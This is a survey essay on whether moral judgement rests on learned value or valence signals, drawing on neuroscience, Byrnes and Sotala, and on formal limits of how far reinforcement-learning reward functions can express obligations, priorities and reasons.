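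People trade food against money, safety, leisure and company. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, argues that they can do this because the brain places very different options on a single continuous scale, which shows both which option is better and by how much. He claims this for many areas of psychology but allows for exceptions. Brain imaging gives his view some support. Activity in two regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, rises with the expected worth of the options people see, whether food, money, attractive faces or moral outcomes. This activity also helps predict how people will trade one kind of good for another.

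Sripada also argues that a brain would struggle to compare goods without a common scale. With 20 kinds of goods there are 190 pairs. If a brain kept a separate exchange rate for each pair, it would have to revise 19 rates whenever one food stopped being nourishing, whereas on a common scale it would revise only that food's value. This is a good argument that a common scale would be useful, though brains may manage with something cruder. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, challenge the usual assumption that such a scale exists, because some goods may have no common measure.

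Intentions raise a different difficulty. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that a standing intention removes conflicting options before the agent works out how good they are. Someone who has decided on a career in medicine may never consider an offer to join a touring band, even though she would rate it highly if she did. A filter that used only value estimates would let the offer through. Sripada could reply that she sticks to her plans because doing so has led to good results before. Then she has a value estimate for keeping to plans, but she still rules out the offer without rating it.

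### Choosing without value estimates

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that brains routinely choose by comparing options on a common scale. They use "economic value" to mean the worth of a single item, such as an orange, in units that apply to every other good. This is closer to reward than to a value estimate. But they also question value estimates for actions, because they think brains may learn what to do without estimating how good each action is.

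Hayden and Niv argue that a neuron whose activity rises with an option's worth may be tracking something else, such as attention or the vigour of the coming movement, since people and animals attend more closely and move more energetically for better things. In one early experiment, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that many researchers credit with computing worth, responded weakly to an option paired with a better one and strongly to the same option paired with a worse one. The neurons seem to have registered a preference between the two options rather than a fixed worth for each. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode worth, two cues that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one cue that promises 0.2 ml. When they wrote, they knew of no experiment that had tried this.

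Their alternative is that brains learn policies directly. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A system with an actor and a critic may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 in the actor, so that it always takes the third action. It behaves as well as possible, but its weights don't show that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

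An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, which Hayden and Niv describe, suggests that people sometimes learn in this way. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward and, separately, which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. They then chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. Anyone who knew how much reward to expect from each would choose the one that sometimes brought a reward. Participants tended to choose the one that sometimes brought a punishment, as though they had learned only to pick it over the other option in its pair. Hayden and Niv concede that some other context effects could also be explained by the brain estimating each option's value and rescaling it to the options on offer.

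Sripada replies that policy learning also relies on a common scale. The learner strengthens or weakens its actions according to the total reward that followed, which combines food, safety and whatever else counts as reward. A single scale therefore shapes the policy during learning, even if the agent never consults it when choosing.

This seems right about learning, but it gives up much of what made valuationism distinctive, which is the claim that agents act on value representations. A player might learn to choose rock, paper and scissors each a third of the time. Sripada says that this policy conveys information about value because it maximises expected reward. But the same policy would be best if the prize were ten times larger, so nothing the player uses to choose a move represents how good it is to win.

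Sripada's answer about shortcuts is stronger. Hayden and Niv point out that people often choose by simple rules, such as picking the apartment that wins on one important feature, without working out the overall worth of any apartment. Sripada asks how people choose the rule. He cites experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman in which people did more model-based planning when the stakes were higher, but only in tasks where planning led to better results. A learned estimate of how much planning improves results can explain that difference between tasks, but a fixed habit of trying harder for more money cannot. So someone who picks an apartment by a simple rule may still have compared that rule with another way of choosing.

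If Hayden and Niv are right, valuationism is false as a claim about every action, though it could still be true of learning and of how people select strategies. Haas's weaker thesis is safer because it allows past attributions of reward to guide selection without a new evaluation at the moment of choice. But her picture of a mind that continually represents things as better or worse would apply to fewer cases. On Hayden and Niv's alternative, the brain could still contain a critic's value estimates, but people would not rank their options by them. The estimates would help explain how someone came to prefer oranges to apples, though they would not be the preference itself.

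### Actions, outcomes and moral judgement

*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) proposes that moral conflict arises between two systems, one that attaches value to actions and one that attaches value to outcomes. It criticises the description some psychologists give of a contest between an emotional system and a rational one. Crockett (2013) makes a related proposal, and both draw on the difference between model-free and model-based learning. Kool (2018) notes that researchers usually match this difference to the one between habits and goal-directed behaviour.

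A child whose parents scold her for hitting may learn a low value estimate for hitting itself, which applies regardless of what a particular blow would achieve. She may also learn that blows hurt, and infer that hitting her brother would have a bad result. These two evaluations usually agree, but they can conflict when a harmful act would prevent a greater harm. For example, if she could save five strangers only by pushing another person in front of a train, she may calculate that pushing would have the better outcome and still recoil from it.

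Verdicts can also conflict when a normally harmful act is harmless. A person might be reluctant to point a toy gun at a friend and pull the trigger even though she knows nothing will happen, much as the model-free rat kept heading for a box whose reward had shrunk. In an experiment published in 2012, Cushman and colleagues found that people are averse to harmless pretend violence. This fits the proposal, since a calculation of outcomes would give little reason for the aversion.

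The aversion has other possible explanations. The gesture may bring real violence to mind, or people may dislike what it expresses towards the friend. Hardly anyone has learned by trial and error what follows from shooting a person, so a model-free estimate of that act's value would have to carry over from milder acts or from other people's reactions. And if Hayden and Niv are right about policies, the reluctance might not involve an estimate. Someone who has learned a policy of almost never threatening people would also hesitate, without representing the threat as bad. She can also notice her hesitation, decide that it is silly in this case, and pull the trigger anyway.

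## Can considered moral judgement be built from quick learned evaluations?

The person who hesitates over the toy gun, decides that her hesitation is silly and pulls the trigger has evaluated the same act twice. Her reluctance was immediate and may well have been learned, while the decision that overruled it seems to be a considered judgement. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the two differ less than they seem to. On his account, thinking a matter over consists of having more thoughts, each with its own quick evaluation, and these evaluations are the substance of everything normative in the brain. He compares them to the atoms in a bacterium. Nobody could understand bacteria without knowing about atoms, but that knowledge is only a small part of what understanding them requires.

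### Thoughts, plans and concepts

Byrnes calls the quick evaluation valence. In the first post of the series, *Introduction* (Byrnes, 2023), he defines it as a brain signal that determines whether a thought stays. Suppose you think of opening the window. If the thought has positive valence, it persists and you may well get up, but if it has negative valence, your brain drops it and looks, partly at random, for another. A bacterium swims in much the same way, continuing in one direction while things go well and otherwise tumbling off in a new one.

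Valence here means motivation, whereas Carruthers and others use the word for pleasantness. A cold person climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater may not enjoy the climb, but the thought "I'm getting a sweater" still has positive valence. Valence combines features of reward and of a value estimate. Sometimes an innate drive, a brain circuit that emits a signal in certain conditions, sets the valence directly, as when a hungry person starts to eat. The rest of the time, the brain estimates the valence from experience, using a process related to TD learning. Drives differ from goals, such as getting out of debt, which involve concepts that a person has to learn.

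Byrnes treats the valence of a thought about a plan as a snap assessment of whether the plan is good, because people tend to carry out plans with positive valence. The valence of an imagined future is likewise an assessment of whether that future is good. If the idea of a sandwich for dinner appeals to you, so will the idea of walking to a café that sells them, and you are likely to go. Byrnes considers these assessments normative rather than predictive. You can picture yourself staying in bed as easily as getting up, and valence determines which you do.

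Thinking about bad futures is harder to explain. If negative valence makes the brain drop a thought, a person who imagines a disaster should stop thinking about it instead of working to prevent it. Byrnes raises this objection himself and concedes that there is a lot of truth in it, since people do neglect to think about how their plans might fail. His partial answer is that people can also think of the disaster's absence as something good to aim for. The difficulty matters for morality, which often requires people to keep thinking about something terrible.

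Concepts have valence too. Byrnes thinks a positive valence for "religion" works as a learned rule of thumb that a plan is more likely to be good the more it has to do with religion, rather than as an assessment of anything in particular. Religion covers everything from ancient Shinto rituals to a Pope-themed souvenir Byrnes once bought at the Vatican, and it would be surprising if all of it were good or all of it bad. People who rely on the rule will misjudge some cases, or else protect the rule by insisting that the awkward cases aren't really religion. Byrnes recommends asking about specifics. He doesn't recommend giving up such rules, because the brain needs some way to assess unfamiliar plans.

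### Adding up the parts of a thought

A thought usually has several parts, and Byrnes suggests that its valence is roughly a weighted average of theirs, with weights that depend on what the thinker is paying attention to. For someone with mixed feelings about going to the gym, "keeping my New Year's resolution" might have a valence of +6 and "a loud, cold room" a valence of −4. When she is thinking mostly about the resolution, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the average is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−4) = 3, and she goes. With the weights reversed, it is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × (−4) = −1, and she stays at home. In this model, valence belongs to the different ways of thinking about going to the gym rather than to the act itself.

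The weighted-average model has obvious counterexamples. Suppose "my rival" has a valence of −6 and "losing" has −4. With equal weights, "my rival loses" gets −5, but most people would enjoy the thought. If they come to dislike the rival more, and "my rival" falls to −10, the average drops to −7 when their pleasure should increase. Byrnes discussed a similar case in the original post and replied that the rival as a target of righteous indignation is a separate concept, which has positive valence. One reader objected that this was an explanation after the fact, and that Byrnes had given little reason to expect a suitable concept to exist in every case. Another suggested that the brain might learn a more complicated function.

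In June 2026, Byrnes rewrote this part to separate the valence guess, which the brain learns from experience, from the actual valence, which determines what happens to the thought. Only the guess has to be roughly additive. The actual valence usually follows the guess, but an innate drive can override it. For example, the guess for "my rival loses" might still be −5, while a social drive that responds to an enemy's defeat sets the actual valence at +4. For thoughts about avoiding something bad, such as a traffic jam, he proposes that people mostly picture the clear road, but may sometimes switch between picturing the bad thing and feeling relief that it isn't there. He says he is unsure of the details.

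The revision is an improvement because neuroscientists could look for a drive. But until they can say independently when each drive overrides the sum, anyone can explain away a wrong sum by citing an override. Moral judgements also depend heavily on small words. "Lying is wrong" and "lying isn't wrong here" have almost the same parts, and no innate drive is an obvious candidate for reversing the sign of the second. Byrnes could give up the additive model, since little else in his account relies on it, but he would then need another explanation of how a thought's valence depends on its structure.

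### Wanting not to want

People also have thoughts about their own wants. Byrnes gives the example of a smoker who is trying to quit. Sometimes the idea of a cigarette has positive valence, so she smokes. But she can see that her urges keep her from quitting, so the thought "I feel an urge to smoke" acquires a negative valence. She then wants to smoke but wishes she didn't want to. What she does depends on which thoughts come to mind and how strong their valence is. She will probably light up if she is imagining the taste, but she may not if she is picturing herself as an onlooker would.

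This explains how people can sincerely announce aims that have little effect on their behaviour. When the smoker declares that she is going to quit, what counts at that moment is the valence of saying so, and speaking makes her think about how she will come across. The months without cigarettes are far away and barely affect that valence. But the model doesn't give her wish to quit any authority over the urge to smoke, since both are valences and the stronger one determines what she does.

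Byrnes sees moral reasoning as a longer series of the same kind. A woman wondering whether to report a colleague for padding his expenses might picture his family if he loses his job, tell herself not to rush, and ask what her friends would think of her if they knew. Each of these thoughts has a valence, some of them conflict, and her beliefs and desires shift as she goes on. Byrnes argues that no step would advance the reasoning without valence. If someone says that you should wear trousers with an even number of belt loops, because otherwise the number would be odd, you will just ask why that is bad. If they say that a policy would bring justice to the oppressed, you will probably be interested, because you already care about that. He thinks the caring ultimately comes from innate drives, in this case social ones such as compassion.

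Byrnes doesn't draw a sharp line between "this is the right thing to do" and "I want to do this". He thinks people learn roughly where to apply the word "moral", and tend to use it for wants that they and those around them approve of.

### Concepts that carry past reward

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, reached a related view by asking what an AI system would have to learn to know what people care about. Economists usually infer preferences from choices, and Sotala thinks this misses too much. In one task for young children, a child points at one of two trays, one with two treats and one with five, and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five and get two, even though they understand the rule. Inferring their preferences from this choice would lead to the odd conclusion that they prefer fewer treats.

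Sotala proposes instead that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received reward, so that she comes to care about those situations for their own sake. The brain records this, at least in part, as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with a concept. He cites DeepMind's Atari-playing program as evidence that learning from reward can shape concepts. When the program played Space Invaders, it tended to form similar internal representations of screens to which it gave similar value estimates, even when the screens looked quite different.

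Byrnes builds on wanting, but Sotala gives priority to liking, because people can want things compulsively without caring about them in any sense that matters. He calls this choice preliminary. The phrase "for their own sake" raises a bigger problem. Sotala distinguishes instrumental values, which lose their appeal when they stop leading to the original reward, from intrinsic values, which remain appealing. But if TD learning keeps correcting a value estimate, the estimate will fall once the reward stops. A girl who came to love honesty because adults praised her for it would gradually stop caring about it once the praise stopped. If she still cares, either something is still rewarding her, perhaps her own approval, or her attachment to honesty is no longer just an estimate of reward.

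Sotala applies the definition to morality by drawing on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that people find reasons for them afterwards. Haidt's best-known example is a story about an adult brother and sister who secretly sleep together once, using contraception, and come to no harm. Most people immediately say this was wrong, then offer reasons the story has ruled out, such as the risk of birth defects. According to Sotala, the concept of incest carries strong negative affect, which produces the verdict before any reasoning starts.

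The philosopher Peter Railton has a higher opinion of such reactions. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) cites him for the view that people learn their morality rather than being born with a moral grammar. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), Railton argues that affect is a sophisticated learning system that can become attuned to reasons a person can't put into words. For example, an experienced teacher may feel uneasy about a joke in class before she can explain that one pupil is being set up for ridicule. Similarly, people who condemn the brother and sister may be responding to the risk the two took with their relationship, which would be a reason against what they did even though it turned out well.

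Byrnes and Railton could agree about how the teacher acquired her unease. But "attuned" implies that her feelings respond to the right things, and whether learned feelings do so depends on what corrects them. If the teacher misreads a joke, she will often find out from the pupil's face. If other people's distress is itself unpleasant to her, her feelings will come to track what hurts people, and the fact that an act hurts people is a reason not to do it. In a community that applauds cruelty to outsiders, the same kind of learning would make her feelings track what wins applause.

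### Teaching a machine to deal fairly

If people's moral judgements do rest on learned evaluations, a machine might be able to learn some of them in a similar way. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi give a practical reason to try: fixing ethical constraints in advance according to any one type of morality is extremely difficult. In *Passing the Moral Turing Test* (2020), Haas suggested starting with a "moral gridworld", a simple simulated environment in which an agent learns to trade monetary profit against fair dealing. A moral Turing test checks whether people can tell a machine's answers to moral questions from a human's.

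Haas's benchmark is the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People often turn down low offers, even though any offer is better than nothing. She uses the game only as a record of how people behave, and doesn't claim that it explains fairness.

An agent could behave fairly in this game without caring about fairness. Suppose the sum is $10, and responders always accept $5 but refuse $2 three times out of four. Offering $2 then earns the proposer 0.25 × 8 = $2 on average, while offering $5 earns $5. An agent rewarded only with money would learn to split the sum evenly, and would go back to offering $2 once responders stopped refusing it. So a gridworld of this kind has to reward fairness separately, or test the agent when unfair offers would earn more.

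Haas's gridworld was a theoretical proposal, but other researchers have since trained agents on the same game. *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) describes agents that learned about fairness by playing against a computer model of a human responder, and that adjusted their behaviour to the responder's simulated emotional state. An agent trained only to maximise its money would also benefit from this adjustment if an angry responder refuses more often.

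Mao and colleagues, including Haas, tried to distinguish moral motives from other motives. They start with a charity volunteer who may only be there to impress a date. If he leaves when the date does, that was probably his reason. More generally, they expect someone who helps for a moral reason to be less easily put off when helping becomes more burdensome. Someone who is never put off by any burden would pass this test by accident, so Mao and colleagues also require the person to respond normally to burdens when morality is not involved.

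In their simulation, a tall agent can reach and eat all the fruit on both trees and shrubs. A short agent can't reach the trees and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent can help by picking and dropping a yellow fruit that the short one has tried and failed to get. The researchers made helping a greater sacrifice by putting a widening desert between the yellow fruit and the red. They also gave the tall agent a reason to help by subtracting from its reward a fraction β of any lead it had over the short agent in recent rewards. With a lead of 4 and a β of 0.75, it lost 3.

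They trained three tall agents, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and tested them on new desert sizes, some larger than any in training. The agent with the highest β kept helping more than the middle one as the sacrifice required grew, and the one with the lowest stopped helping altogether. The team did not run the second half of the test, on morally neutral behaviour, and they say that nothing yet follows about the agents' moral cognition. They doubt that the agents would have behaved differently if the short agent had been absent. The experimenters also set each agent's concern for the other through β, so the agents learned only how to act on that concern in new conditions. That ability is useful, but nothing in it resembles the woman asking herself whether to report her colleague.

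### Why a judgement is made and whether it is right

Byrnes's account has the merit that it can explain why someone judges as she does without assuming that she is right. The same mechanism would produce a kind verdict in one person and a vicious one in another. Byrnes doubts that the process has a fixed endpoint. If there is a true morality unrelated to human drives, he says, people's reasoning would arrive at it only by happy coincidence. A person who comes to like a new way of thinking will reason differently afterwards, so her conclusions, unlike those that follow from mathematical axioms, may depend on the order in which she considers things. Sotala makes a similar point about dilemmas, since an intuition that loses in one may be weaker in the next. Byrnes also expects people to reach different moral views because drives such as compassion and the wish for admiration vary in strength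 from person to person.

None of this shows that moral judgements are false. The appeal to coincidence works only against a morality that is independent of human drives. If suffering is bad partly because of how creatures like us respond to it, then it's no coincidence that our drives lead us to judge it bad. Byrnes also doesn't think that people should stop caring about justice if there is no true morality. The desire for justice and the desire to sit down after standing too long both come from drives, and the absence of moral truth is no reason to favour the desire to sit down.

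People sometimes seem to judge against all their inclinations. A juror might dislike the defendant, want to go home, and know that her friends expect a conviction, yet vote to acquit because the evidence is too weak. Byrnes would say that some part of the thought must have appealed to her, perhaps the idea of being a fair person, or she wouldn't have done it. He adds that this should seem almost true by definition. But then her vote can't count as evidence for his account, since he would have said the same whichever way she voted. She would also insist that she was thinking about the evidence and not about what sort of person she is, and his account leaves that out.

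Cases in which someone makes a moral judgement but doesn't act on it are a harder test. A man may be convinced that he ought to give away most of his income and feel no pull towards doing it. Byrnes offers a possible explanation by distinguishing real valence from imagined valence. Just as you can imagine being furious while you are only mildly annoyed, the man might imagine that a better person would find giving appealing. But that would be a thought about valence, describing how somebody would feel. If it is his judgement, then at least one moral judgement is a belief rather than a quick evaluation. Sotala admits related gaps in his own theory. It doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, and it wouldn't have predicted the finding that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements, which favour the best overall outcome.

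People also change their minds because of arguments. Suppose a man sees nothing wrong with an employer who rejects applicants for their accent. A friend reminds him how angry he was when a firm rejected his daughter for hers. He looks for a relevant difference between the cases, can't find one, and reluctantly gives up his view. Valence explains part of this, since he cares about his daughter and dislikes being inconsistent. But he could have escaped the inconsistency just as well by deciding that the firm had treated his daughter fairly, or by changing the subject. And whether the two cases are alike doesn't depend on how he feels about them. He has to be able to represent the likeness, which he does with what Byrnes calls the world-model, the part of the brain that produces thoughts for valence to keep or discard.

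A bad argument might have moved him just as much. Sotala quotes Haidt, who says that people consider a problem until one side feels right and then stop. Someone who holds a view because of an argument should be willing to reconsider it when the argument turns out to be faulty, even if the conclusion still feels right. People can learn to do this, and Byrnes can explain how, since the thought "I will check this carefully" may acquire positive valence like any other thought. But that valence makes people responsive to reasons only if their checking finds real mistakes, and a person can enjoy feeling that they were careful without finding any.

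## Can a reward signal express obligations and reasons?

The juror who votes to acquit against her inclinations thinks she is required to acquit, not merely that acquitting is better, and she can give her reason, which is that the evidence is weak. To train a machine to meet the same standard by reward, we would have to express that requirement in numbers. Computer scientists have worked out in some detail when this is possible.

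### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed that a reward signal can express any goal. His reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is maximising the expected sum of a single number that an agent receives over time. We can treat complying with an obligation as a goal, although the obligation itself is not obviously a goal.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies when the hypothesis holds. It treats a goal as a set of preferences, held by the agent or its designer, over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. A reward function can match these preferences if and only if they satisfy five conditions.

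Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Preferences must be complete, so that for any two options you either prefer one or are indifferent between them. They must also be transitive, so that if you prefer an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, you prefer an apple to chocolate. Independence requires that if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate. Continuity requires that if you rank a banana between an apple and chocolate, there are some odds at which you are indifferent between a gamble for an apple or chocolate and a certain banana.

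Preferences that meet these four conditions give every whole history a utility. One could then define the reward for each step as the utility it adds, but the agent might have to remember its entire past to compute it. The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, lets the agent compute the reward from the latest step alone. It requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies their difference in utility by some factor from 0 to 1, so the step can never reverse which history is better. For example, if the difference is 10 and the factor is 0.9, adding the step reduces the difference to 9.

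Obligations often depend on the past in a way that breaks this condition. If you borrowed £20 from a colleague on Monday, it is better to give her £20 on Friday than to keep it. If you borrowed nothing, keeping the money may well be better, so the loan can reverse the order of Friday's options. Including the debt in what the agent observes on Friday solves this, because the reward can then depend on it. But somebody must already have recognised that debts matter and arranged for the agent to keep track of them.

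The other conditions are also open to dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that completeness conflicts with the view that some goods, such as happiness and justice, have no common measure. Being unable to compare two things differs from being indifferent between them. If you are indifferent between two holidays, a small discount on one will make you prefer it. But a judge torn between justice and mercy would probably still be torn if the merciful sentence became one day longer.

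Continuity rules out absolute priorities. Suppose baking a cake is better than doing nothing, which is better than killing someone. Continuity then requires that at some probability of killing someone, perhaps one in a trillion, gambling for the cake is exactly as good as doing nothing. People accept this kind of risk when they drive to a bakery, although the trade sounds monstrous. A defender of absolute prohibitions can reply that they forbid deliberate killing, not every remote risk of death.

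Independence fails for some goals that include a limit. Suppose a company wants its robot to deliver as many parcels as it can while causing at most one complaint a day on average. Each day, plan A delivers 6 parcels and causes one complaint, while plan B delivers 10 and causes two. The company prefers A, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot follows its plan or stays in the depot. Plan A then averages 3 parcels and half a complaint, while plan B averages 5 parcels and one complaint. Both are within the limit, so the company prefers B. Bowling and colleagues use an abstract case of the same kind to show that constrained goals can violate independence and continuity.

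### Two acceptable policies and no reward function

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that some very simple tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the current state and action. In the paper's setup, a designer has a task in mind for a learner and can communicate it only by writing such a function. One kind of task is a set of acceptable policies. This resembles a deontic judgement because it sorts ways of behaving into acceptable and unacceptable.

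Suppose a robot alternates between two corridors, whatever actions it takes. In each corridor it can keep left (action a) or keep right (action b). It may use either side, but it must use the same side in both corridors so that people know where to walk. The only acceptable policies are therefore "always a" and "always b".

Suppose a reward function makes both acceptable policies, "always a" and "always b", optimal. Then a and b must both be best actions in each corridor. But any policy that takes a best action in every state is optimal, so the mixed policies, which the reward function was meant to exclude, are optimal too.

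Requiring only that the acceptable policies earn more than the mixed ones doesn't help. Let a₁ and b₁ be the total discounted rewards from each action in the first corridor, and a₂ and b₂ the totals for the second. The acceptable policies earn a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂, while the mixed ones earn a₁ + b₂ and b₁ + a₂, so both pairs have the same sum. If the acceptable policies earn 12 and 8, the mixed ones earn 20 between them, so at least one of them earns 10 or more, which is more than the acceptable policy that earns 8.

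A reward function fails here for the same reason as in the debt example: the side the robot should take in the second corridor depends on which side it took in the first. Alice can fix this by adding the robot's last choice to the state and penalising switching sides. The result is therefore a limit on what reward functions can express under a given description of the world, and a richer description can remove it.

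Such failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward function. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer sets a reward function could express. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists. However, even if a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward function that works in both. A designer who wants a machine to follow the same rule everywhere may therefore need to know in advance where the machine will operate.

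Reward also cannot distinguish policies that differ only in situations that never arise. If one of two shop assistants would steal if left alone with the till, but neither is ever left alone, they behave identically and earn the same reward. Bowling and colleagues compare policies only by the histories that result, so they exclude by assumption any preference between two such policies. This is sensible for many purposes, but people who judge character also care what someone would have done.

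### Fair shares, risks and open options

Designers often want a machine to balance several considerations, and they can give each its own reward before combining them. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a single reward function can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if that ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. They compare their theorem to one by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

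Suppose a care robot has ten hours to divide between Ann and Ben, and its designers want to rank policies by how much the worse-off patient receives. An even split ranks first because each patient gets five hours, whereas giving all ten to one leaves the other with none. A weighted sum of the patients' hours cannot express this ranking. If Ann's hours have weight v and Ben's have weight w, the even split scores 5v + 5w, giving everything to Ann scores 10v, and giving everything to Ben scores 10w. The even split's score is the average of the other two, so at least one of them must be as high or higher. A weighted sum also cannot express strict priorities, in which one consideration always comes first and the others only break ties.

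*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a related argument about animals. The body has lethal limits, so a drive works more like a minimum standard than an amount to maximise. Extra food does not make up for a lack of oxygen. People can also meet many obligations by doing enough of something, and are free beyond that point. A designer could heavily penalise falling short, which may be adequate in practice, but a large enough gain elsewhere would still justify a slightly higher chance of falling short.

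Attitudes to risk are also hard to express as rewards. A cautious designer might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, though the second averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate show that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no way of rewriting the rewards for each step produces the standard forms of risk aversion across all possible histories. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, which the reward for a single step does not reflect.

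They also describe modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, an agent can obey "you should always be able to return to the start" without ever returning. Some moral requirements have this form. A nursing robot should leave a patient able to refuse treatment even if she is certain to accept. In a known environment, designers can list the states in which she can no longer refuse and penalise the robot for entering them. But no single reward function expresses a modal task in every environment, unless removing the reference to what is possible would leave the task effectively unchanged.

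For any policy that fixes an action for each state, a designer can write a reward function that gives 1 when the agent takes that action and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate use a stricter test that also considers how the reward ranks imperfect policies, because training in complex environments rarely finds the best one. There is also a philosophical reason not to rely on this method, which is that the function just lists answers, so somebody has to know what is right in every state before writing it.

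### What the numbers stand for

A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare reward to the grammatical form of a sentence. Different reward functions can express the same preferences, just as different sentences can describe the same event. On their view, the numbers get their meaning from those preferences. A reward of −100 for crossing a private garden therefore expresses a preference that other rewards can outweigh, not a prohibition. The agent will cross if the short cut brings a parcel with a reward of 150.

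Knoks and Slavkovik consider which normative terms could apply to each part of a reinforcement learner when a reward function supplies the standard. By that standard, an action in a given state is good if its reward is positive. An action with a negative reward can still be good in a wider sense if it belongs to the optimal policy, as grinding coffee might. Belonging to the optimal policy also makes an action right and a fitting response. Whole policies can also be good, right or fitting, depending on how much reward they produce. Reward comes in degrees, so it cannot be right or wrong. At most, it represents an amount of goodness or badness, or a reason for or against an action.

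If the right action is defined as the optimal one, a policy that collects 19 cans a day is wrong when another collects 20. Ordinary morality usually permits more than the best option. For example, someone who gives generously to charity does nothing wrong by not giving slightly more. A designer could count every policy whose total reward exceeds some threshold as permissible, but the rewards don't determine the threshold, and an agent trained to maximise them would ignore it.

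Knoks and Slavkovik see two problems with treating rewards as reasons. An action has only one reward, whereas there are usually several reasons for and against it. More importantly, in their view, reasons such as promises and harms differ in kind, so they should not be treated as mere numbers that can always be added up. Smoking a cigarette, for example, is pleasant but unhealthy. If the pleasure counts as +3 and the harm as −5, the agent receives −2, just as it would from an action with nothing in its favour and a single drawback worth −2. Someone who breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child still owes an apology, but in a sum the broken promise only makes the total slightly smaller. An agent that can cite only the total will also give poor explanations, since "it maximised the reward" does not identify what made the action right.

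The lack of separate reasons is less serious for policies, because a policy leads to many rewards and each can count as a reason for or against it. A single number also does not limit what an agent can learn from it. A student who gets only a mark for each essay can still learn to weigh evidence, style and originality separately. But she cannot tell from the mark which of them earned it, and she may learn to use long words because they please the examiner.

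### Cake or Death

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) proposed reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decisions and illustrated it with a problem called "Cake or Death". Knoks and Slavkovik use the problem to test their analysis. In the problem, an agent does not know whether the ethical act is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It can act at once or first ask a companion, who knows the answer. Baking earns a reward of 1 if it is the ethical act, and killing earns 3 if it is.

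If the two possibilities are equally likely, every other reward is 0, and asking carries no penalty, then baking at once earns 0.5 on average and killing at once earns 1.5. Asking and then doing what the companion recommends earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman concluded that a reinforcement learner can find the sensible policy, which is to ask.

Knoks and Slavkovik credit the example with including a "true ethical utility function", since this provides a standard by which actions can be morally right or wrong. But by that standard, killing three people is morally best in one of the two cases. They also object that the agent's policy is sensible because it maximises expected reward, and that maximising expected reward does not make a policy moral. In a parallel example about self-interest, an agent would ask whether it is rational to eat nutritious food or commit suicide,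 and then act on the answer.

One can defend the example by saying that the agent takes the murderous case seriously only because it knows so little, a reading Knoks and Slavkovik allow. People are also wise to ask when they are unsure what is right. But a person told to kill three people would start to doubt her adviser, and this agent has no basis for doubt. On the assumptions above, it would also kill if it couldn't ask, since 1.5 is more than 0.5. The agent can learn when to seek moral advice, but the morality comes from the companion and the reward function.

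### Separate rewards and separate judges

Some researchers try to keep different reasons distinct by giving the agent several rewards. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues in which each value has its own reward function and the values have a fixed order of importance. The agent maximises the reward for the most important value first, then for the next, and so on. Such vectors of rewards can express more than single numbers can, but they violate at least one of the five conditions.

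This system can represent different reasons for an action, but Knoks and Slavkovik object that the relative importance of those reasons never changes. Saving a child outweighs keeping a dinner promise, yet a solemn promise may outweigh a trivial benefit to a child. They also question counting the agent's own achievement as an ethical value. If achievement ranks above a genuine moral value, the agent will sometimes learn to sacrifice that value for its own success. The system learns to estimate how well a policy serves each value, but the designers' ordering settles every conflict between values.

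Another approach replaces the hand-written reward function with artificial judges. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, a thesis chapter on agents that manage energy use, assigns one judge to each moral value. The judges apply explicit rules to classify each part of an action as moral, immoral or neutral. Under one rule, for instance, buying more than 100 watts from the national grid counts against local autonomy. A judge's score is the fraction of its non-neutral verdicts that are moral, or 0.5 if all its verdicts are neutral.

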